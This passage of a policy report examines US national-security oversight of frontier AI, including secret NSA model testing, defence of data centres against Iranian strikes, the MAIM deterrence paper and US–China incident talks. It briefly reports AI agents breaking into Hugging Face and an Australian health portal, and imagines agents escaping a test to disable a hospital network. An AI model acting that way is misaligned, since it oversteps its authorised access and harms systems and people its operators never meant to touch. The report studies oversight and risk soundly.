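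The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework but refused to say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress criticised the approach as "ad-hoc". In late August Kosiba did not confirm that the access scheme was fully working, and the NSA was still helping to carry out the order in September, according to Defense One (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed basic questions about it, including which models it covers. So there is no good public evidence on how many models the agencies have reviewed or whether any review has made anyone safer.

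The testing programme has at least one large gap, because the White House told developers in August that open-weight models would not be included. The same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can withdraw a closed model from its own servers if a dangerous ability comes to light but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

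The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can tell whether the government has treated applicants consistently.

The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government officials would still make the final decision. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

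These changes would probably help find technical errors. They would do less to stop a political decision, since the assessors depend on the Pentagon for much of their work and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The extra step would also take time, and 30 days is already short. Publishing criteria for trusted partners seems easier, because it need not reveal anything about the classified tests.

### Civilian testing in America and Britain

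Civilian bodies tested frontier models before the NSA took on its new role. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration and gave it access to major models before and after public release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with more companies. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials were not using the agreements to block releases. The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science ministry, also tests models before release under voluntary arrangements. Levi and colleagues consider its role more firmly established than the American framework's.

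| | Order 14409 | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Security agencies; the NSA director decides which models qualify | Civilian centre in the Commerce Department | Civilian institute in the science ministry |
| Main subject | Advanced cyber abilities | National security risks of frontier models | Safety and security risks |
| Access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after public release | Before public release |
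| Openness | Tests and framework are secret | Has published some evaluations | Has published some evaluations |

Civilian testers can publish more than the NSA can, and they don't attack foreign networks themselves. In November 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model, showing that testers can report useful results without revealing every method. But civilian testers know less than the NSA about how foreign states break into networks, and may not recognise that a model has reinvented a secret technique.

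A sensible division of work would let CAISI deal with developers and publish what it can, while the NSA supplies classified tests. But the administration may be moving in a different direction, since the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House that he valued the NSA's expertise but wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the agency and to publish where possible. CAISI's agreements with developers did not themselves guarantee public results, as the Congressional Research Service observed, so officials could stop publication without breaking them.

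### Working with allies

A lab may store its model weights in several countries, so a spy who fails to steal them in California can try a data centre in an allied country. The United States shares much of its intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes partnership. The five countries' security ministers also meet regularly in the Five Country Ministerial. NSPM-11 calls for a State Department strategy to share findings about foreign AI with allies.

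The rules on sharing the models themselves are less settled. Conner asks whether the secret American framework prevents developers from showing their models to other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to the systems it was set up to test. More governments are preparing to ask for early access. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to create an AI security institute, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research organisation.

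Sharing a model's weights with another government creates another place from which someone could steal them. Allies can avoid most of that risk by testing the model through a secure connection to the developer's servers and exchanging the results. Two institutes that test the same model separately can also correct each other's mistakes, if the American side lets them compare results.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

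On 4 October, five days after the White House Accord with leading AI companies, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The name comes from the president's order that officials say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and does not mean that the force works only on superhuman systems.

Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities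 and how the government should respond.

The force will also examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). This could be its most useful work, because a single office that received such reports quickly could compare them and warn other companies. Such an office might have traced the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's agents sooner.

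Clayton can call on every American intelligence agency. But Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he has been a corporate lawyer, financial regulator and prosecutor rather than an AI specialist. The leaders named at the launch did not include the heads of the NSA, CISA or CAISI, which do most of the technical work. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." An official whose main concern is winning the race may be slow to recommend precautions that could delay American companies.

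The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead the task force, which will work with Clayton's group. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is supposed to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. The department did not cite any completed cases when it announced these targets.

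Prosecutors can deter an engineer in California who would go to prison if caught. They have much less influence over a foreign intelligence officer who never leaves his own country, and a conviction does not bring stolen weights back. The task force will therefore be most useful against insiders and against the American resellers and front companies that help foreign buyers.

### An agency that attacks as well as defends

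The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and both jobs involve finding software flaws. If it finds a flaw in a common operating system, it can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who uses the system, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The NSA kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool around it. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and the following month the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

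Frontier models intensify the conflict between exploiting software flaws and reporting them. According to the New York Times, the NSA has been assessing how well Mythos can find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency with 30 days of early access to a better model might find hundreds of flaws before anyone else could use the model to look for them. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has to report them.

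Defenders of the NSA's role can reply that its advice is valuable because it has experience attacking networks. The United States also has the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several departments weigh whether to disclose a flaw or withhold it. But that process allows secrecy, and the departments would have to work much faster if models found thousands of flaws.

The rule should be firmer when agencies help AI companies. Agencies should tell a lab about every weakness they find in its own systems, because a lab that suspects them of withholding some will not let them in. When a model finds flaws in other companies' software during a review, agencies should normally disclose them, and CISA or the clearinghouse should keep a list of them that the NSA can't edit. The NSA would lose some opportunities to spy, but that seems acceptable because rival states may soon have models that find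 the same flaws.

### Secret criteria

Under the order, even the engineers who built a model may not learn how it scored. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that companies cannot challenge their scores because they can see neither the scores nor the tests, Breaking Defense reported. Hickok adds that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, provides no role for Congress's auditors at GAO, and gives journalists no way to obtain the criteria through freedom of information requests.

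The threshold can be public even though there is a strong case for keeping the test questions secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have long stated publicly how strong an encryption product or how fast a computer must be before controls apply, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A government could similarly announce that a model qualifies if it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a major operating system without human help. Developers would then know what qualifies a model, and a spy would learn little from the announcement.

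De Mooy also suggests a public first screen based on computing power, which, like RAND's compute threshold, could miss a small but capable model. For the classified part, cleared members of Congress and GAO staff could compare decisions on different companies' models to check that similar scores led to similar treatment.

### Voluntary schemes that are hard to refuse

Companies have reason to doubt that they can safely decline to take part. Levi and colleagues note that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that a company that does so may find it harder to win federal contracts or become a trusted partner. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further and calls the framework voluntary "in name only", arguing that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing the government take Anthropic's models offline. Conner wrote both that article and the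 later one in Lawfare, so they are not independent judgements.

Critics on the other side of politics have similar worries. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck offers one serious reply in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. He argues that a president cannot go beyond a voluntary scheme without Congress, because existing laws provide no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit their models. Another serious reply is that the weak safeguards on Anthropic's models may have justified the intervention. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that another administration might have done the same.

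Neither reply fully answers the complaint. If the president lacks authority to require a review, using export controls to pressure companies into one gets around that limit. One shutdown followed by one delayed launch doesn't prove that officials intended such pressure, but careful lawyers at OpenAI would have considered the possibility. Congress could resolve the dispute by requiring a short review of the most dangerous models, with public criteria and a right of appeal. Companies could no longer refuse a review, but the law would protect them against demands that have no legal basis.

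### Limits on domestic surveillance

American law restricts how intelligence agencies may collect information about people in the United States. The NSA generally needs a court order to target an American's communications, and the CIA has no police powers at home. These limits matter at an AI company because its servers hold millions of private conversations. If the NSA searched a lab's traffic for Chinese accounts distilling its models, it would also see Americans asking about their health, marriages and politics.

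NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and makes agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. Kosiba said people at the NSA would always check that its use of AI complied with the law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances as lip service. An agency's promises about its own conduct are weaker than checks by a court or an outside inspector.

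The law still allows most of the help that labs need. An agency can give a lab a list of suspicious internet addresses, and the lab can search its own records without showing the agency its customers' conversations. If the search finds evidence of a crime, the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant. This is slower than giving the NSA a permanent connection to the lab's servers, but urgent cases can follow emergency procedures that a court reviews afterwards. Penetration tests can use dummy data, and model reviews can use prompts that the testers write themselves.

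## Military defence of data centres and the response of rival states

Intelligence agencies can warn a developer of a drone attack but can't shoot the drones down. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

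Governments now have to decide how far their armed forces should protect the data centres that train and run frontier models, and consider how a rival state would interpret that protection.

### What happened in the Gulf

AWS confirmed the March damage within two days, and Fortune (2026) quoted its statement that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. Some later reports are much less certain.

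| Date in 2026 | Reported attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE and damage one in Bahrain | AWS confirmed it |
| Early April | An Iranian strike starts a fire at a company's site in Bahrain | Bahrain confirmed the fire but didn't name the company; AWS later reported damage in several parts of its Bahrain operation |
| Early April | Iran hits an Oracle data centre in Dubai | Iranian claim, not verified |
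| July | Cruise missiles destroy Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain | Iranian claim |

Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported the ministry's statement about the April fire, and IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* reported the Dubai claim. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported the July claim, which came from Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

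Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", clusters of data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. This backup fails if an enemy hits several zones at once. On 1 March two of AWS's three UAE zones went offline, which interrupted banking and payments. In September AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one UAE zone, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most Bahrain customers had already moved their work to other regions on the company's advice.

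An AI developer could protect itself in a similar way by keeping a copy of its model weights in a distant region. But each copy gives thieves another target, and a copy doesn't replace the chips the developer needs to continue training.

None of these reports identifies a frontier training run at the damaged sites. However, Small Wars Journal reported that on 3 April an Iranian Revolutionary Guard general published a video with satellite images of OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and threatened to strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. A US-Israeli missile also hit the digital security centre of Iran's Bank Sepah, which allegedly had ties to the Iranian military, according to the Asia Society.

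### What armed forces could add

Private guards and local police can deal with trespassers, burglars and a lone gunman, but they can't stop a missile and would probably lose a fight with trained commandos.

Air defence is the clearest military contribution, but it is scarce and expensive. Published estimates put an Iranian Shahed drone at roughly $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million. Firing two interceptors at each of 20 drones would cost $160 million, while the drones would cost $700,000. Guns, jammers and small interceptor drones are much cheaper, so they are a better choice against slow drones, but they are little use against ballistic missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) states that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles.

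A rapid reaction force is a cheaper option. The data centre's own guards, fences and locked doors delay the attackers until soldiers stationed nearby can arrive and stop them. This works only if the delay is longer than the soldiers' journey. If attackers need 12 minutes to reach the computer halls and the soldiers need 25 to arrive, the soldiers will be too late to stop the attack.

Building on military land puts the data centre closer to such a force and lets a base commander keep strangers well away from it. The government has already offered some federal land for private AI data centres. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, both part of the nuclear weapons complex.

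If hackers attack a lab from servers abroad, US Cyber Command can break into those servers and disable them, which would be illegal for a company. The disruption may last only days, because the hackers can rent new machines. The servers may also belong to innocent people whose computers the hackers have taken over.

Finally, a government can threaten to retaliate. This works only if the enemy believes that the government will identify the attacker and carry out the threat. Identifying the attacker is difficult after a cyberattack. OpenAI, for example, needed about a week to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Threats also have less effect on a country that is already under attack. American forces were bombing Iran when it struck the AWS sites, so Iran had less to lose by adding data centres to its targets.

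### How the United States guards nuclear sites

Nuclear sites are a useful comparison because some belong to the armed forces, some to a civilian department and some to private companies.

| Site | Who guards it | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based nuclear missiles | Air Force security forces | The Pentagon |
| Weapons plants, such as Pantex in Texas and Y-12 at Oak Ridge | Armed guards employed by contractors | The Energy Department |
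| Commercial power reactors | Private guards paid for by the plant's owner | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

The Air Force spreads its missile silos over thousands of square miles and doesn't post guards permanently at each one. Alarms alert armed teams, who travel by road or helicopter. The silo's heavy door is meant to keep intruders out until they arrive.

The Atomic Energy Act lets contractors' guards at nuclear weapons plants carry firearms and make arrests. The Energy Department gives them a classified description, known as a design basis threat, of the attackers they have to defeat. Physical security for the weapons complex costs roughly $1 billion a year. Even so, in July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant and reached the outside wall of the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Some cameras were broken,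 and guards had become used to false alarms.

Commercial nuclear reactors are the closest match for a privately owned data centre. In the US, their owners must be able to defeat attacks by criminals and terrorists up to a limit set by the regulator, called the design basis threat. The regulator tests them with mock attacks at least every three years. Owners don't have to defend against an attack by "an enemy of the United States", and the state is responsible for dealing with foreign armed forces. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted this exemption in 1967, after an opponent of the Turkey Point plant in Florida asked whether it could withstand an attack from Cuba.

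That division of work would suit data centres well. A regulator could define the attackers a developer must stop and send teams to test its guards, while the Pentagon planned for missiles and commandos. American data centres have no equivalent rule, so it isn't clear where a company's responsibility ends.

Other parts of the nuclear model are harder to apply to data centres. A thief has to enter a weapons plant to steal uranium, but can steal model weights over a network from another continent. A missile silo can run on emergency power, while a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and depends on lines and substations outside its fence. A saboteur could stop a training run by destroying a few transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. Spare transformers and backup cooling might therefore protect a data centre better than another hundred guards.

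### Limits on soldiers at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the main armed services to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Under it, soldiers generally couldn't patrol a private data centre in Virginia, search its employees or arrest protesters at the gate.

The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't stop the armed forces from shooting down an enemy missile, because that isn't law enforcement. They can also guard their own bases, which is another advantage of putting data centres on military land. State governors can use the National Guard under state command, and the Insurrection Act lets the president send troops in some emergencies. Small drones are harder to deal with because the operator could be a foreign agent or a hobbyist. The Pentagon's peacetime authority to bring down drones at home covers only certain facilities and missions,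 so Congress may have to extend it before soldiers could protect a commercial site from them.

These limits are worth keeping, because a president who could post troops at any important company could use them to intimidate it. A law that named a few sites, allowed soldiers to act only against armed attack, and expired unless Congress renewed it would meet most of the need for military defence.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

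Under the law of armed conflict, a military may not attack civilian property. It may attack an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A civilian data centre can lose its protection when armed forces use it.

Militaries commonly use commercial cloud services. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that AWS hosts the American military's Maven Smart System and that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on a public cloud. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

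An attack on a data centre that armed forces use is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That harm can include lost hospital records or a failure of the payment system. RUSI thinks Iran very probably targeted the UAE data centres deliberately, but very probably didn't know whether American or Israeli forces used them. An attacker may have no reliable way to tell a military site from a civilian one, because cloud companies don't publish lists of customers and can move a customer's work between buildings within minutes.

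A frontier lab could reduce the danger by running military work in separate buildings, far from its public services and from cities. The enemy might not believe that the work was separate, and the separation would be incomplete if one data centre trained a model that both customers and soldiers used. Lawyers could disagree on whether training a future military model is already an effective contribution to military action.

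Soldiers and missile batteries are lawful targets in a war, so placing them beside a civilian data centre makes it more likely to be hit. Moving the data centre onto a military base could be worse, because the base is already a target. Military land offers good protection against spies and saboteurs in peacetime, but a remote civilian site might be safer in a war with a state that has accurate missiles.

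### Mutual assured AI malfunction

So far the attacker has been an enemy in an existing war, but a paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang considers whether a state might attack in peacetime to stop a rival from building an AI system that would dominate the attacking state. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They call their proposed deterrence regime mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

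They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, a much narrower meaning than the Trump administration gives the term. They think the most dangerous route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AIs do AI research and design their own successors with little human help. Speeding up research even tenfold would fit ten years of progress into one.

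Their argument has four premises:

- A state that controlled superintelligence might be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces or cripple their infrastructure. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, so its rivals have reason to fear either result.
- Those rivals can find out about the project before it succeeds.
- They can disable it fairly easily, and the developer can't prevent this at an acceptable cost.
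- They would rather accept the risks of sabotage than wait.

If all four hold, a state that tries to dominate the others should expect them to wreck its project, so it has little reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the AI powers, and they rank the possible attacks from least to most violent.

| Step | What the rival does | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
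| Espionage | Reads a lab's messages, hacks employees' phones | Network security, staff vetting |
| Covert sabotage | Steals weights, secretly spoils a training run, makes chips fail more often | Isolated networks, checks on data and hardware |
| Overt cyberattack | Deletes code, disables cooling or a nearby power plant | Backups, spare equipment, military cyber defence |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants | Air defence, distance, threat of retaliation |
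| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI | General military deterrence |

Hendrycks and colleagues take as their model for covert sabotage Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Sabotage of a training run is also hard to detect, because the results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. If a model turns out worse than expected, its developers may blame their own method. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect physical attacks to be unnecessary.

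The comparison with nuclear weapons is about shared vulnerability. During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack without expecting destruction in return, and in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both agreed to limit defences that might have upset this balance. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres. They also recommend building these centres far from cities, telling rivals clearly which actions would bring which response, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

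The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker on timing and damage. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack it can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack before the danger arrives, based on a guess about what a model will be able to do. A nuclear exchange would destroy both countries, but a developer whose training run is spoiled loses some months and a lot of money, and can then try again with better security.

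### Would the threat work?

Suppose Chinese leaders count American dominance through AI as a loss of 100. A covert cyberattack and a missile strike would each have a 50% chance of stopping the American project. The leaders count the diplomatic trouble from a cyberattack as a loss of 2, and they count a missile strike as a loss of 20 because it might start a war. If they think the project has a 10% chance of producing dominance, either attack lowers their expected loss from dominance by 5 (half of 10% of 100), so only the cyberattack is worthwhile. The missile strike becomes worthwhile only when they put the chance of dominance above 40%.

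This example depends on that estimated chance, which is hard to get right because progress in AI is hard to observe. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but they can't show whether the models inside have begun to improve themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. That may have been true when they wrote, but governments and labs are trying to remove this weakness. Even a rival that could read a lab's messages might misjudge its progress, because the lab's own staff can misjudge their models.

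Their second answer is that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. AI systems might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was keeping to agreed limits, without revealing any secrets. They admit this is speculative. Both countries would also have to trust the inspecting system, which either side might have tampered with.

The threshold for an attack is also vague. AI already helps to write the software for new AI, and there is no obvious point at which this help becomes an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make the ladder of responses common knowledge, which would help a government recognise a cyberattack as a limited warning rather than the start of a war. But the ladder describes the responses more clearly than the actions that would trigger them. A rule could limit the computing power used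 in one training run or the amount of research AI systems do unsupervised. Both limits would be hard to check, and more efficient methods could make the limit on computing power obsolete.

A developer might also try to put its computers out of reach by building underground, but the paper makes a strong case against this. Construction would take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, later expansion would be prohibitively hard, and spies could sabotage the site while it was being built. A rival could also threaten something else the country valued instead.

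The reply is less convincing when the computers are spread over many sites. Training one model across distant sites is still hard, but copies of a finished model can work in many places at once. If those copies do the research, a rival would have to hit far more targets to stop it. States may also fortify data centres for ordinary reasons. After the Iranian attacks, the UAE began to consider dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities for a major AI project, The Times of Israel reported. A rival couldn't easily tell such precautions from preparations to seek dominance.

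The Gulf attacks support one part of MAIM by showing that a state can put commercial data centres out of action with fairly cheap weapons. They are much weaker evidence about whether China would attack an American lab in peacetime. Iran was already at war, it hit general cloud services, and it wasn't trying to stop an AI project. The threat to Stargate was also a threat of reprisal for American bombing. Great powers could probably sabotage one another's AI projects, but nobody has shown that they would do it at the right moment or that fear of sabotage restrains anyone now.

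### Security that calms a rival and security that alarms it

Better security can slow a race. A lab that expects China to steal its next model within weeks gains little from a long lead and may release the model quickly to earn what it can. If the weights are safe, the lab can spend more time testing. Good security also reassures rivals, because terrorists or criminals who stole a dangerous model could use it against anyone.

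In the example above, suppose better network security cuts the cyberattack's chance of success from one in two to one in ten. At a 10% chance of dominance, the attack now reduces China's expected loss by only 1, less than its cost of 2. The missile is still too costly, so China does nothing.

But the same security may hide the project, and Chinese leaders may assume the worst about what they can't see. If their estimate rises to 50%, the cyberattack has a benefit of 5 and a loss of 2, for a net gain of 3. The missile strike has a benefit of 25 and a loss of 20, for a net gain of 5, so they now have more reason to choose the missile. With the old, weaker security, a cyberattack would have been a much better choice even at 50%, so the improved defences have pushed them towards the more violent option. The numbers are invented, but the danger is real whenever a government both hides and hardens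 a project.

Leaving American labs easy to hack isn't a sensible way to avoid this. Criminals and smaller states would use the same weaknesses, and a rival that can quietly spoil a training run can also steal the result. A government would do better to protect the weights fully while telling rivals more about the project's purpose and limits. It could announce the size of its largest data centres, publish safety tests and invite discussion of what each side considers threatening, all without revealing a training method. Fortifying a secret site deep underground would undermine this reassurance, and the case for it is weak anyway because of the cost.

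### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but mostly about accidents. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that China's calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

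InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China communication channel on AI incidents and did not define which incidents it covers or what information each side would share.

Specialists have suggested which incidents the planned US-China AI channel should handle. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said the channel would likely be used if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia has since said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, so such an incident is plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague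 Melanie Sisson said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

If an American lab's agents escaped from a test and disabled a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese officials who traced the attack to the United States would have to decide whether the Pentagon had ordered it. A prompt call might persuade them that it was an accident, especially if American officials could supply technical details and stop the agents. But American officials couldn't make that call until they knew what had happened. Triolo therefore said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A delay like OpenAI's after the Hugging Face break-in would be dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers.

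On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to also exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still described the alert channel as something they had agreed to set up.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported this alongside an account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control". Bessent's statement is evidence of a political understanding, but it doesn't define a major military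 action or give either side a way to check what the other does.

The talks have not slowed the competition. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

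The agreements also leave out nearly everything MAIM would need. They set no limit on AI development, provide for no inspections and don't specify which projects either country would consider a threat. An incident channel can still prevent a war that starts because a government mistakes an accident for an attack. Officials could make it useful by agreeing on a short list of incidents that require a call, appointing technical staff on both sides who can answer at any hour, and rehearsing with an invented case.

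## Military use of frontier models and who sets the limits

The Pentagon may have to defend frontier labs against foreign states, and it also buys their models. A lab may find it hard to refuse a military job if the Pentagon also gives it threat warnings and helps it vet staff. Officials whose operations rely on one company's model also have a reason to overlook its weak security, because suspending the model would disrupt their own work.

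### How the models reach the armed forces

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American developers, including Anthropic, in July 2025. Defence and intelligence staff have reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, on its classified systems.

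A classified network has no ordinary internet connection, so a developer generally can't see how its model is used there. The developer also can't change the model without help, because officials have to bring in and install each update.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces in January 2026 to become an "AI-first" fighting force, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several companies. Nguyen describes using several suppliers as a hedge against any one becoming a choke point.

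The sums requested for 2027 are far larger than the 2025 contracts. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Both requests depend on a special budget package that Congress may not pass. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026).

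### The rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). The 2012 text, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once activated. The directive allows such weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told reporters that it sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

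The directive mainly requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it has never clearly defined "appropriate". The Pentagon told NOTUS that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive, and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. The claim that a human is always in the loop goes further than the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, since a weapon that chooses its own target after activation may involve a person only at the start.

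Frontier models fit these rules poorly. A language model that ranks targets for an officer is not an autonomous weapon under the definition, but a hurried officer may approve whatever it puts first. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, but no new version appears to be public.

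### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the court's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

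The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

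The contractor ban probably mattered more to Anthropic than the lost contract. When the company went public in November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion, about 10,000 times the contract's maximum value. But under the ban, a defence contractor whose engineers write code with Claude must now keep it out of every Pentagon project.

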